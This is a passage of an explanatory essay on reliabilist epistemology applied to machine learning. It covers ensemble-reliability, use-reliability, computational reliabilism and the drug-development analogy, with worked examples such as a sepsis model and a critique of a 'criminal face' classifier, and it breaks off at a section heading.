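# Reliabilism about machine learning: ensemble-reliability and use-reliability as grounds for trusting outputs

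## Reliable processes, justified beliefs and opaque models

Reliabilism is a family of views in epistemology. Its best-known version, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers have applied this idea to machine learning, where people often have to act on the output of a model whose workings they cannot follow. On this view, they may still believe the output if they have good evidence that the whole system works, including the trained model, its data, software, hardware, interface and stated purpose. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, distinguish two things such evidence can support: ensemble-reliability, which is a system's disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context, and use-reliability, which is its disposition to do so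 in a new context.

Suppose a hospital doctor opens a patient's record and sees "high risk" beside the word sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A machine-learning model computed the label from the patient's measurements. The doctor cannot see which measurements mattered, and the engineers who built the model may not be able to say either. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, mention a similar real case. NarxCare, a system widely used in the United States, scores patients on their probability of becoming addicted to pain medication or misusing it. A physician who sees a high score may start to doubt the patient's reports of pain. So it can matter a good deal whether the person reading such an output ought to believe it.

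### What makes a belief justified

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge, but most philosophers still treat justification as necessary for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). A doctor who picks the right diagnosis by tossing a coin has a true belief but no justification for it.

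If a colleague asked why they believed the label, many doctors would probably answer that the hospital had tested the software and it was usually right, which is roughly a reliabilist answer. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general take this attitude to machine learning without naming it, and that this helps explain why they have adopted black-box models so widely.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the careful version in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. Perception, memory and good reasoning are mostly right and produce justified beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization are wrong much of the time and produce unjustified ones. Goldman argued that earlier theories left out where a belief came from. They tied justification to some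 feature of the belief itself, such as the believer's inability to doubt it, but a religious fanatic may be unable to doubt the tenets of the faith without being justified in believing them.

Justification comes in degrees. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because beliefs based on distant glimpses are wrong more often. The process that produces a belief does not have to be perfect to justify it, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declined to say exactly how reliable the process must be.

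Goldman used "process" to mean a general procedure that turns inputs into outputs, since only something that can run many times can be right 80% of the time. A trained model fits that description closely. But Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's own nervous system as part of the process. When a doctor relies on a model, this restriction includes the doctor's reading of the screen, which may be flawless, but excludes what happens in the computer, where most of the errors worth worrying about occur.

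There seem to be two ways round this. One is to widen the process to include the machine. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, attributes this approach to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, for whom the process is an algorithm running on a computer, and is reliable if a high proportion of its outputs accurately represent the facts. The other way is closer to Goldman's text. Goldman called reasoning conditionally reliable if it mostly yields true conclusions from true premises, and held that its conclusions are justified only if the premises are. The doctor could then reason from "this system's labels are usually right" and "the label is 'high risk'" to a belief about the patient. The reasoning is good, but somebody still has to justify the premise about the system.

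### Whether the doctor has to know that the system works

The philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that amounts to knowledge with a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A working thermometer is a good guide to the temperature because of how it responds to heat, whether or not anybody understands how it works. Process reliabilism treats belief similarly, which makes it a form of externalism, the view that the justification of a belief can depend partly on facts outside the thinker's own perspective. Internalists deny this and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, think that if two people are exactly alike on the inside, the same beliefs are justified for both.

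Suppose two doctors at different hospitals have the same training and the same thoughts, and see the same label on their screens. One hospital's model works, but the other's broke overnight after a software update and nobody has noticed. An internalist has to say that either both doctors are justified in believing the label or neither is. A process reliabilist who counts the model as part of the process can say that only the doctor with the working model is justified, although neither doctor could tell the difference. Goldman accepted this kind of result. People often forget the evidence that first convinced them of something, and their belief can remain justified even if they can no longer say why.

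The classic objection to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people feel that Norman isn't justified in believing this, even though the process behind the belief is reliable. Some externalists accept that his belief is justified. Others add a further condition to reliability. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs against mental lists of processes whose track records they already know something about, and that clairvoyance is not among the processes they approve.

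A doctor whose hospital has installed an untested model that happens to be excellent is in much the same position as Norman. A hospital cannot buy software just because it might, unknown to anyone, be reliable, so accounts of machine learning tend to require more than reliability itself. Ratti and Zuchowski define both of their criteria as properties of the system, but they mostly discuss the kinds of documentation that would give practitioners reasons to believe that a system has those properties. They also say that they use "reliable" more broadly than Goldman did, though the meanings may overlap. The resulting view is externalist about what makes an output worth believing, but it also holds that users should have reasons to think the system is reliable.

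### A good record and a good disposition

In Goldman's definition, a "tendency" to produce true beliefs could mean a frequency, so that most of the beliefs the process actually produces over the long run are true. It could also mean a propensity, which includes what the process would produce in circumstances that never arise. Goldman left this vague on purpose. He thought people ordinarily assume that the success rate they have observed would roughly hold both in the long run and in other realistic situations, and so have no reason to separate the two meanings.

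In machine learning, that assumption is often in dispute. A model that was right about 950 of the last 1,000 patients has a good frequency. Its propensity also covers whether it would still be right if the laboratory replaced its blood analyser, which the record alone may not settle. A new model has no record with patients but may still have an excellent propensity. Durán reads Humphreys as a frequency theorist. Ratti and Zuchowski talk of dispositions, so for them past results are evidence of reliability rather than reliability itself.

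### How developers train and test a model

Most of that evidence starts with a test. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the basic procedure for supervised learning, in which developers start from examples that pair an input X (here, a patient's measurements) with a known label Y (whether the patient developed sepsis). The theory assumes that the examples are a random sample from some probability distribution P. Training searches a large family of functions for a function f that gives the right label as often as possible. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a fresh example from P.

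A model's accuracy on its training examples can greatly overstate its accuracy on new ones, because a flexible enough model can fit the accidents of its training data, a failure known as overfitting. A deep neural network can even fit pure noise, and then it fails on anything new. Developers therefore divide the data into a training set, which they use to choose f, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how accurate f is. They can use the test set only once for this, because if they adjust the model after seeing the results and test again on the same examples, the test data has influenced the choice of model and the estimate will be too high. Holding back a test set also leaves fewer examples to learn from.

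If they keep to the rules, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that the chance of the success rate on N test examples missing the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²). For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution P, so it does not extend to a hospital with different patients.

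Accuracy is also only one of several scores. Here are some invented results for the sepsis model on 1,000 patients from a test set:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "high risk" | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classified correctly, 910 (80 plus 830) out of 1,000, or 91%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flagged, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag, 830 out of 900, or about 92%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, 80 out of 150, or about 53%.

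An accuracy of 91% is only slightly better than the 90% that a program would score by never flagging anybody. A doctor looking at a "high risk" label needs to know the precision above all. If the doctor infers from the label that the patient will develop sepsis, that belief will be true only about 53% of the time, which is hardly what reliabilists mean by reliable. The label does strongly support the belief that the patient is much likelier than most to develop sepsis, since the rate among all 1,000 patients is 10%. Precision also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 17%. How reliable the model is therefore depends on which belief is at issue and which cases count, and choosing the cases is itself a hard problem.

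### What the doctor cannot see

Nobody needed to know how the model arrives at its labels to obtain these scores. This ignorance is usually called epistemic opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the usual definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being the person is. A course in computer science might teach the doctor some of these elements, but it would not reduce essential opacity.

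Humphreys compares the situation with a mathematical proof, in which one reader may regard a step as an important part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. What counts as relevant can therefore vary with the reader. Durán adds that mathematicians can survey a proof, going through the steps that matter, and that this is how they become justified in believing the theorem. Nobody can survey a large computation that way, because it has too many steps and they go by too fast.

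The definition sets such a high bar that the laboratory's blood analyser is probably opaque to the doctor too, yet doctors routinely believe blood results. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long argued over whether the user of an instrument has to know what happens between input and output. Speed may also matter less for machine learning than for simulations. In a passage from 2004 that Durán quotes, Humphreys suggests that a computation slow enough for a person to follow would become transparent. That is plausible where scientists wrote the equations, but someone with unlimited patience could check every multiplication in a neural network and still not understand how the numbers relate to sepsis.

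In machine learning, both the finished model and the training that produced it can be opaque. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, an earlier draft of their paper, Ratti and Zuchowski describe a neural network that sorts MRI scans into cancerous and non-cancerous. During training, the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) change so many times that keeping a detailed record of them is impractical. After training, the user still doesn't know how each pixel or group of pixels contributes to the result. A complete log of the training run could still leave the role of the pixels obscure, and a full account of the finished network would not explain why training settled on that network rather than another.

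### Relying on a system and trusting it

People talk about trusting AI, but in moral philosophy trust usually means more than expecting good results. Durán and Pozzi describe it as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify with goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Patients rely on a physician to make accurate diagnoses, but they also expect the physician to act in their interest, and can reasonably feel betrayed if the physician doesn't. A driver whose car won't start can reasonably feel disappointed, but not betrayed. Trust can also be misplaced. Zholia Alemi's patients very likely trusted her, though she practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification.

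Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this fuller sense. Ensemble-reliability and use-reliability don't depend on the answer, because they concern reliance, which is a matter of whether a person has good grounds to expect correct outputs. Ratti and Zuchowski set the distinction between trust and reliance aside in a footnote, on the ground that discussions of trust presuppose reliability anyway. That seems fair for their purposes, since the doctor with the sepsis label needs some reason to think the label is right but doesn't need the software to care about the patient.

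Philosophers offer two rival accounts of what that reason could be. Transparency justifies an output by showing how the model's inner workings produced it. Computational reliabilism justifies an output by establishing, with evidence from outside the algorithm, that a reliable system generated it. Durán (2026) defends computational reliabilism against transparency in *Beyond Transparency*.

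## Computational reliabilism and its indicators of reliability

Durán and the philosopher Nico Formanek set out computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust* (2018) as an account of computer simulations. They hold that when a reliable computational process leads someone to believe a claim about its results, that belief is justified. This applies Goldman's process reliabilism to computation instead of perception or memory. Durán has since extended the account to machine learning.

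The principle alone doesn't help the doctor with the sepsis label, who cannot tell whether m is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore name four sources of evidence of reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt 2026) lists them as verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

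Verification checks that a program computes what its designers intended, and validation compares its results with the world. If an algorithm forecasts how a patient's disease will progress, developers can compare the forecast with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Robustness analysis varies the inputs or assumptions to see whether the result survives. A sepsis label that flips when the patient's temperature changes by a tenth of a degree is a bad sign. Ordinary robustness tests may miss inputs that an attacker has designed to fool the system, so Schmidt and Blatt think developers may have to test more widely and keep testing.

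The history of implementations matters because programmers tend to keep methods that worked and drop those that failed. Expert knowledge guides the many choices for which there is no standard procedure. Durán cites an experiment by van Rijn and Hutter, who found that the final performance of deep learning models depended on how different researchers chose the models' settings.

### Three types of indicator

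In his later work, Durán calls such items reliability indicators. An indicator can be any method, metric, practice or piece of expertise that counts towards an algorithm's reliability. He sorts them into three types.

The first indicator is technical performance, which includes accuracy, the handling of data and errors, and tests on unfamiliar cases. Durán illustrates it with a failure, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers tested its software too little to catch critical bugs. Nobody had properly trained operators to understand its cryptic error messages, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism for software failures. Some patients received overdoses of radiation.

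The second type, scientific practice, concerns whether a system draws on established knowledge. The BenevolentAI system searches biomedical data for useful drugs. A team led by Richardson used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The system links diseases, genes and approved drugs in a knowledge graph, which showed the team how baricitinib might stop the virus from entering cells. Durán imagines a twin system that picks a drug purely by finding patterns in data, which he calls "just a bunch of data analysis". He thinks researchers would be less justified in believing its output. But if both systems picked effective drugs equally often, a process reliabilist would have to treat them alike. The built-in biology matters only if it gives reason to expect the first system to pick better drugs.

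The third type is social assessment, which covers what scientists and others do with an algorithm and its outputs. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes it as the practices that keep reliability open to challenge, audit and correction. After Richardson's team announced its result, another researcher, Favalli, warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. Richardson's team largely agreed, and accepted that BenevolentAI's advice was reliable only within limits.

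Debates like this can change what people should believe about a drug without changing how often the system is right. A good clinical trial would justify believing that baricitinib works even if the drug had been chosen at random. Durán partly concedes this when he says that if people reinterpret the output of a purely data-driven system using what they already know, the reliability shifts from the system to them.

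### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main example of an unreliable system is one with very good test scores. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang 2016) reprints the original paper about it with a reply to critics. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. The 1,126 photos of "non-criminals" came from the internet. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 came from published notices of wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. (Their breakdown by offence, 235 violent and 536 non-violent, adds up to 771, not 730.) They trained four kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart. The best was a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images.

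The network classified 89.51% of the photos correctly. A program that called nobody a criminal would have classified 61% correctly. Wu and Zhang also report an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.9540. Durán mistakes this second figure for the accuracy and concludes that the network was right about 95% of the time. The network gives each photo a score, and photos above a chosen cut-off count as "criminal". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "criminal" photo scores higher than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one, so it measures how well the network ranks photos, whatever the cut-off. If every "criminal" photo scored 0.4 and every other photo 0.3, the AUC would be a perfect 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the network would call nobody a criminal and be right only 61% of the time.

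Wu and Zhang knew that people would doubt the result, so they tested it by assigning the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and training the classifiers again. Average accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, and they took this to rule out overfitting. But the test doesn't rule out that a network had only learned to tell police photos from website photos. Such a network would also have dropped to chance, because random labels have no connection with where a photo came from.

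Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, think something like this happened. All the "criminal" photos came from the police and all the others from the web, so any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the label perfectly. Wu and Zhang had anticipated part of this objection. They cropped the photos to the face, evened out the lighting and, in one test, added enough random noise to mask traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88%, still well above 61%. Three simpler classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost about two to six percentage points.

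That makes cameras a less likely explanation, but people may also look different in the two kinds of photo. Most of the "non-criminal" pictures were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, where people presumably want to look pleasant. Wu and Zhang say they controlled for smiles but not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese students and colleagues found the typical "non-criminal" faces somewhat more relaxed. One of the three features that best separated the groups was the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, which was wider in the "non-criminals", as it would be if they were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang also had no data on the men's social and economic status, and expected the classifier to do worse if they could control for it.

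Bowyer and colleagues also doubt that the labels have a correct answer. They imagine photos of one man before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. It is hard to say which of these a perfect classifier should label "criminal", and the law varies between places and over time. "This man has been convicted of a crime" is at least true or false, but if "criminal" means something deeper about his character, it isn't clear what would make the network's label correct.

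### Why the outputs stay unjustified

Durán thinks the classifier does well on technical performance but fails on scientific practice. Its categories have no connection with research on crime, criminal psychology or the law, and Wu and Zhang did not consult the psychologists and legal officers who could have pointed this out. He concludes that they are not justified in believing that someone is a criminal on the basis of facial traits alone, however accurate the network is. He compares the classifier with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

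A process reliabilist can reject the outputs more simply. Wu and Zhang themselves worked out how often the label would be right for a man picked from the general population. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of the population are criminals. The probability that a flagged man is a criminal is then

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%.

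They offered this calculation to calm their critics, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of their methods. The calculation means that even if the test results were sound, a person who believed the label would be wrong more than 95% of the time. The reported accuracy came from a collection in which 39% of the men were "criminals".

Durán's remark that accuracy doesn't matter goes further than reliabilism allows. Suppose a machine could identify people with criminal convictions from their photos, and was right 99% of the time in every country and every decade, though nobody knew how it worked. A process reliabilist would have to accept that its outputs justified believing that someone had a conviction. Similarly, someone who used Ptolemy's model to predict where Mars would appear was justified in expecting it there, though not in believing the model's account of the orbits.

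Durán's point works better as the claim that background knowledge affects how much evidence a test result provides. Nobody has a good explanation of why a face should reveal a criminal conviction, so when a network does well on one collection of photos, a flaw in the collection is much more likely to explain the result than a real link between faces and convictions. Durán also presents the case as a failure of transparency because, he says, Wu and Zhang appeal to the inner functions of their network when they cite the AUC. But anyone can compute an AUC from the scores and the labels without looking inside the network.

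### How to weigh the indicators

Durán acknowledges that he leaves some questions open, including how much weight each indicator deserves, which should come first and what to do when they conflict. He replies that the answers depend on the context, the aims and the community involved, and that science revises its standards over time. This is a fair description of science, but it gives a hospital little help in choosing software. Two honest assessors could agree on how a system does on every indicator and still disagree about whether it is reliable, and a company could emphasise whichever indicators its product does well on.

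He does say that technical performance and scientific knowledge are each necessary for justification and that neither is sufficient, which is enough to reject the face classifier without any weighing. But elsewhere he allows that a purely data-driven system might produce justified beliefs if the relevant community later checks its outputs against what the community knows. The system itself would then not need to contain any scientific knowledge.

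Some conflicts between indicators disappear once it is clear which belief is at stake. Caruana and colleagues discuss a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Durán accepts that this was statistically accurate and says the system had indicators of the first two types in its favour. Physicians still found it unreliable because they had assumed its predictions were based on all patients receiving the same care, when asthma patients received different care. The output was a good guide to how asthma patients would do with their usual care, but a poor one to whether they needed less of it. A hospital shouldn't use the score to send people home, and it can see this without deciding whether the statistics outweigh the physicians' objections.

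### Duede's argument

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that the familiar reasons for believing something is reliable don't carry over to deep learning. He considers track records, instruments and experts.

The track record of deep learning in general is no evidence that a given model is reliable, because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away. The model's own test results are more informative, but training can produce many models that score equally well on the test and behave very differently in use. Scientists can't easily rule out the bad ones, because they can't see what each model has learned. Duede adds that events we would expect to be very rare are fairly common in many real-world domains, so a test set may leave out many of them.

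This argument is stronger for new settings than for the one where developers tested the model. Each test answer is either right or wrong, so Hoeffding's inequality holds even if the data are full of oddities, and a large test still gives a good estimate of the error rate in the original setting. The inequality gives little information about how bad the rare errors will be, a problem that Humphreys raised.

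Duede distinguishes instruments that work through a physical process from those that work by carrying out a procedure. A Geiger counter is of the first kind, because radiation causes an electrical charge to form in its tube. People can rely on such instruments without understanding them, as astronomers did with telescopes before anyone could explain refraction, because the physical process produces the result. A simulation is of the second kind, and scientists can rely on it because they know the mathematical principles behind its procedure and when those principles apply. Neither reason applies to a deep learning model, because no direct causal connection with the world produces its answers and nobody knows what principles, if any, its learned weights embody.

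Durán compares the reliability of algorithms with that of a microscope, which he traces to the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and a scientific community that can judge the observer's reports. The comparison is awkward for neural networks, which can have skilled users and a critical community but have nothing that corresponds to the laws of optics. A trained network will give the same label to the same scan every time, much as mercury always expands when heated, but the pattern that linked the pixels to the disease in the training data may not hold elsewhere.

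Duede thinks experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they say and other experts can check those reasons. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it, provided other mathematicians have checked the proof. If a model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can check them in this way. Techniques that estimate which parts of an input affected the output only let researchers guess at what the model was responding to.

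Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on new grounds, and he is hopeful about methods that treat a model as something to observe and experiment on. Durán could accept much of this, because Duede shows that none of the three grounds is enough by itself, whereas computational reliabilism combines many kinds of evidence, including experiments on the model. But combining them helps only if one kind of evidence covers the gaps in another. Wu and Zhang could not have found out whether their network had learned to recognise the source by running ten more tests on the same kind of photo.

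### How far the evidence is external

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, separates three things people want from the view: a way around opacity, a justification for believing that computational processes and their results are reliable, and reassurance that trust in them is possible. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an excellent test record may justify believing that a model is reliable while leaving it as opaque as before.

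Schmidt and Blatt, citing Alvarado, say that the four sources reduce the need for transparency without removing it. With Therac-25, for example, anyone could have noticed the cryptic error messages from the outside, but verifying the software would have required examining the code. Durán's technical indicators also include the choice of architecture, which is internal to the system. So the evidence is external mainly in that nobody has to trace how a particular output was produced.

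In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen instead complains that no account explicitly deals with both opacity and agency. She says that some, like Durán and Formanek's, deal with opacity, while others deal with agency when scientists depend on machines for knowledge.

### Whether a demand for reasons is still reliabilism

A system can be reliable even if nobody has reason to think so, as with the doctor whose model is excellent but untested. People can also have excellent reasons to think an unreliable system is reliable, as with the doctor whose well-tested model broke overnight.

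The first doctor's belief is justified under the 2018 principle, which requires only that the process be reliable. But Durán and Formanek also ask people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process is reliable. They refer to the JJ-principle, according to which a person who is justified in believing something must also be justified in believing that they are justified. The first doctor is not justified by that standard.

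Durán's later statements don't settle the matter. In an unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he writes that people are justified once they have identified the appropriate indicators, which seems to make the second doctor's belief justified. In *Beyond Transparency*, he says that a belief in an output is justified if and only if a reliable system generated the output, which makes the second doctor's belief unjustified. This later definition also requires that developers built and maintained the system according to a range of indicators, but not that the doctor knows about them.

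Schmidt and Blatt call computational reliabilism a hybrid because it combines an external condition, that the process is in fact reliable, with an internal one, that the person has reasons to think so. They defend the internal condition on practical grounds. A police officer who sends a robot into a suspected bomb laboratory can't step outside their own point of view to see whether the robot is reliable, and can only go by the evidence they have. (Schmidt and Blatt also count the officer's own interpretation of the robot's results as part of the process.)

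A strict reliabilist could accept the demand for reasons as advice to hospitals choosing software, but it is harder to accept as a condition on justification. If every justified belief needs a further justified belief about its justification, that one needs another, and so on without end. The condition would also deny justification to the beliefs of small children, who can see that there is a dog in the room but can't defend the reliability of their eyesight.

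We can keep most of the demand without the JJ-principle. On Goldman's account, a doctor who reasons from the premise that the system's labels are usually right already needs a justification for that premise. This doesn't cover a doctor who believes the label without reasoning this way, but it fits most careful uses of a model.

The premise is then justified if judging systems by their indicators is itself reliable, that is, if most of the systems people approve this way turn out to work. Researchers could measure this by following approved systems and counting how many fail, but Durán gives no such figures.

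## From drug development to the learning ensemble

Doctors have long relied on treatments without understanding why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they are still unsure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should treat black-box models the same way. He thought good tests should be enough reason to rely on a model, just as good trials are enough reason to prescribe lithium, and that rejecting accurate models because nobody can explain them would harm patients.

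London also thought that the results of trials are often better supported than the theories behind them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes a *Lancet* article that makes a similar argument about acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists disagree about how it works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

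Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View and objects that validation is not enough when doctor and patient make a decision together. Suppose an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a patient with breast cancer. The doctor can say that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but can't say why it ranks this treatment above the others. This is a real gap, but understanding the model may not be the only way to fill it. A patient choosing between two drugs probably wants to know how similar patients fared on each, and trials can often show that even if nobody knows how either drug works. A system that estimated the outcome of every option would meet much of the same need.

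### Three shared properties

Ratti and Zuchowski take from London three properties that drugs and models share. The first is associationism. Researchers learn about a drug by linking its use to an improvement in patients, and a model learns which patterns in its inputs go with which labels, usually without tracking causes. The second is atheoreticity, meaning that the link doesn't depend on a theory of the subject. Nobody programs an account of sepsis into the sepsis model, and the result of a drug trial stands even if the theory that inspired the drug is wrong. The third is opacity. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that a drug's mechanism of action, the chain of events by which it affects the body, can be so complicated that no one will ever fully understand it.

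The analogy with drug development is weakest for associationism. A randomised trial can show that a drug caused an improvement, because patients are assigned to it at random. Testing a model on patients held back from training shows only how often its labels are right. That may be enough for a doctor to predict who will develop sepsis, but it doesn't show what would happen if the doctor changed the treatment. The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk had this limitation.

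### What drug development produces

Trials are only part of how medicine copes with these gaps. In *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, Kimmelman and London (2015) argue that the main product of drug development is information. A molecule is likely to be toxic unless doctors know the dose, the schedule, which patients are likely to benefit and how to manage the side effects. They call the molecule and this information together an intervention ensemble, and point out that regulators approve the ensemble, not just the molecule.

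Developers look for the best value of each item and for the limits beyond which the treatment stops being useful. A drug that protects the brain after a stroke might work best at three hours, but many patients reach hospital later, so doctors also need to know when the drug is no longer worth giving. To find out, researchers may have to give it to some patients too late. A well-designed trial that fails can still show where a treatment stops working, which is one reason London and Kimmelman, in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, are fairly relaxed about the roughly 90% of drugs that enter clinical development but never win approval.

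Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, divides the ensemble into three dimensions: treatment, population and outcome. These are the main entries for belimumab, a drug for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues:

| Dimension | Component | Belimumab |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Dose | 10 mg per kg of body weight |
| | Schedule | Three doses two weeks apart, then one every four weeks |
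| | Delivery | Infusion into a vein |
| | Other treatment | Standard care |
| | Precaution | Monitoring for hypersensitivity |
| Population | Disease | Active systemic lupus |
| | Diagnostic test | Certain antibodies in the blood |
| | Age | Adults, excluding the elderly |
| | Who must not take it | Anyone with an earlier severe allergic reaction to it |
| Outcome | Measure | SLE Responder Index, a measure of response in lupus |
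| | Duration | One year |

Belimumab failed its first phase 2 trial, missing its targets for disease activity at 24 weeks and time to first flare-up. A second look at the data suggested that patients with faulty B cells, a type of immune cell, had improved on a different measure, the SLE Responder Index. Human Genome Sciences then ran two phase 3 trials that enrolled only such patients and used that index as the main measure. Both succeeded, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug. The developers had changed the patient population and the main outcome measure while keeping the same molecule.

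Anyone who searches a failed trial for patients and measures that look better has a good chance of finding some by luck, so the company needed new trials to confirm the result. The new trials served roughly the same purpose as a test set in machine learning.

### A strategy rather than a prediction

How much this tells us about models depends on the kind of analogy. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse described predictive analogies, in which people infer that two things that share some properties also share a further one. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that since other planets resemble the Earth, it was reasonable to think they might have living creatures too. A predictive argument about models would be that they share the three properties with drugs, and trials work for drugs, so trials must work for models. Ratti and Zuchowski reject this argument because the three properties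 don't imply that trials will work, even for drugs. Medical researchers learned from experience that trials work for drugs.

They call the analogy generative instead, meaning that it supplies a research strategy. Their model is the physicist George Gamow. After Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a code that translates an alphabet of four letters (the DNA bases) into one of twenty (the amino acids). This turned part of the problem into arithmetic. Pairs of bases give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, too few for twenty amino acids, while triplets give 64. Researchers then tried different coding schemes on the best computers they had.

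Generative analogies can fail too. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin treated atoms as vortices, but the analogy was unproductive, apparently because vortex theory could not account for what is inside an atom. Ratti and Zuchowski say that few such failures are on record because scientists usually drop an unproductive idea without writing it up, which also makes it hard to know how often these analogies succeed.

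Calling the analogy generative makes it easier to defend, since drugs and models can differ in many ways as long as the strategy is useful. But a generative analogy alone gives a hospital no reason to believe a model's output. That reason has to come from the results of following the strategy.

### The learning ensemble

The strategy is to assemble for each ML system the kind of information that drug developers assemble for each molecule. Ratti and Zuchowski call the result a learning ensemble, which is unrelated to ensemble learning, a technique that combines the predictions of several models. They define a learning ensemble as a set of components c₁, c₂, …, cₙ that, within the boundaries b of specific conditions sc₁, sc₂, …, scₙ, give reasons to believe that a system S is ensemble-reliable. If those conditions hold within the same boundaries in a new context, there is also reason to believe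 that S is use-reliable there.

For the sepsis model, the components might include a description of the training data and the test scores. The conditions might include the patient's age, with boundaries of 18 and 90 years, and the time since the last blood test, with a boundary of six hours. An adult ward that tests every patient's blood every four hours would fall inside those boundaries. A children's ward would fall outside them, so the ensemble would give no reason to rely on the model there, even if the model happened to work.

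Ratti and Zuchowski sort the components into three dimensions, based on guidelines for reporting medical AI research. The "boundaries of reliability" dimension covers the circumstances in which developers built the system, the steps they took and why they took them. The performance dimension covers the scores and why the developers chose them. The functional dimension covers what the system is for, the evidence that it can do this, and how its purpose fits what experts in the field know.

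The meaning of ensemble-reliability differs slightly between drugs and models. For drugs, Ratti and Zuchowski apply the term to the practice of assembling an ensemble, and the practice is reliable if it shows that useful drugs are useful and useless ones are useless. For models, they define it as a disposition of the system. A hospital should care about both senses, since a careful evaluation can succeed in the first sense by correctly rejecting a model that isn't ensemble-reliable in the second.

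The terms ensemble-reliability and use-reliability come from this one paper, from August 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it yet. The underlying idea is older. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), including London, had already worked out an intervention ensemble for an AI system, although Ratti and Zuchowski write that the parallel with medicine had not gone beyond "a fascinating suggestion".

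Their example is IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The ensemble includes the system's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (90%), the trial conditions (standardised cameras, and operators with four hours of training), and the fact that nobody had directly tested whether patients were better off. One of the ensemble's six elements is a plan for monitoring the system after release, which Ratti and Zuchowski don't list as a separate component.

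### Where models differ from drugs

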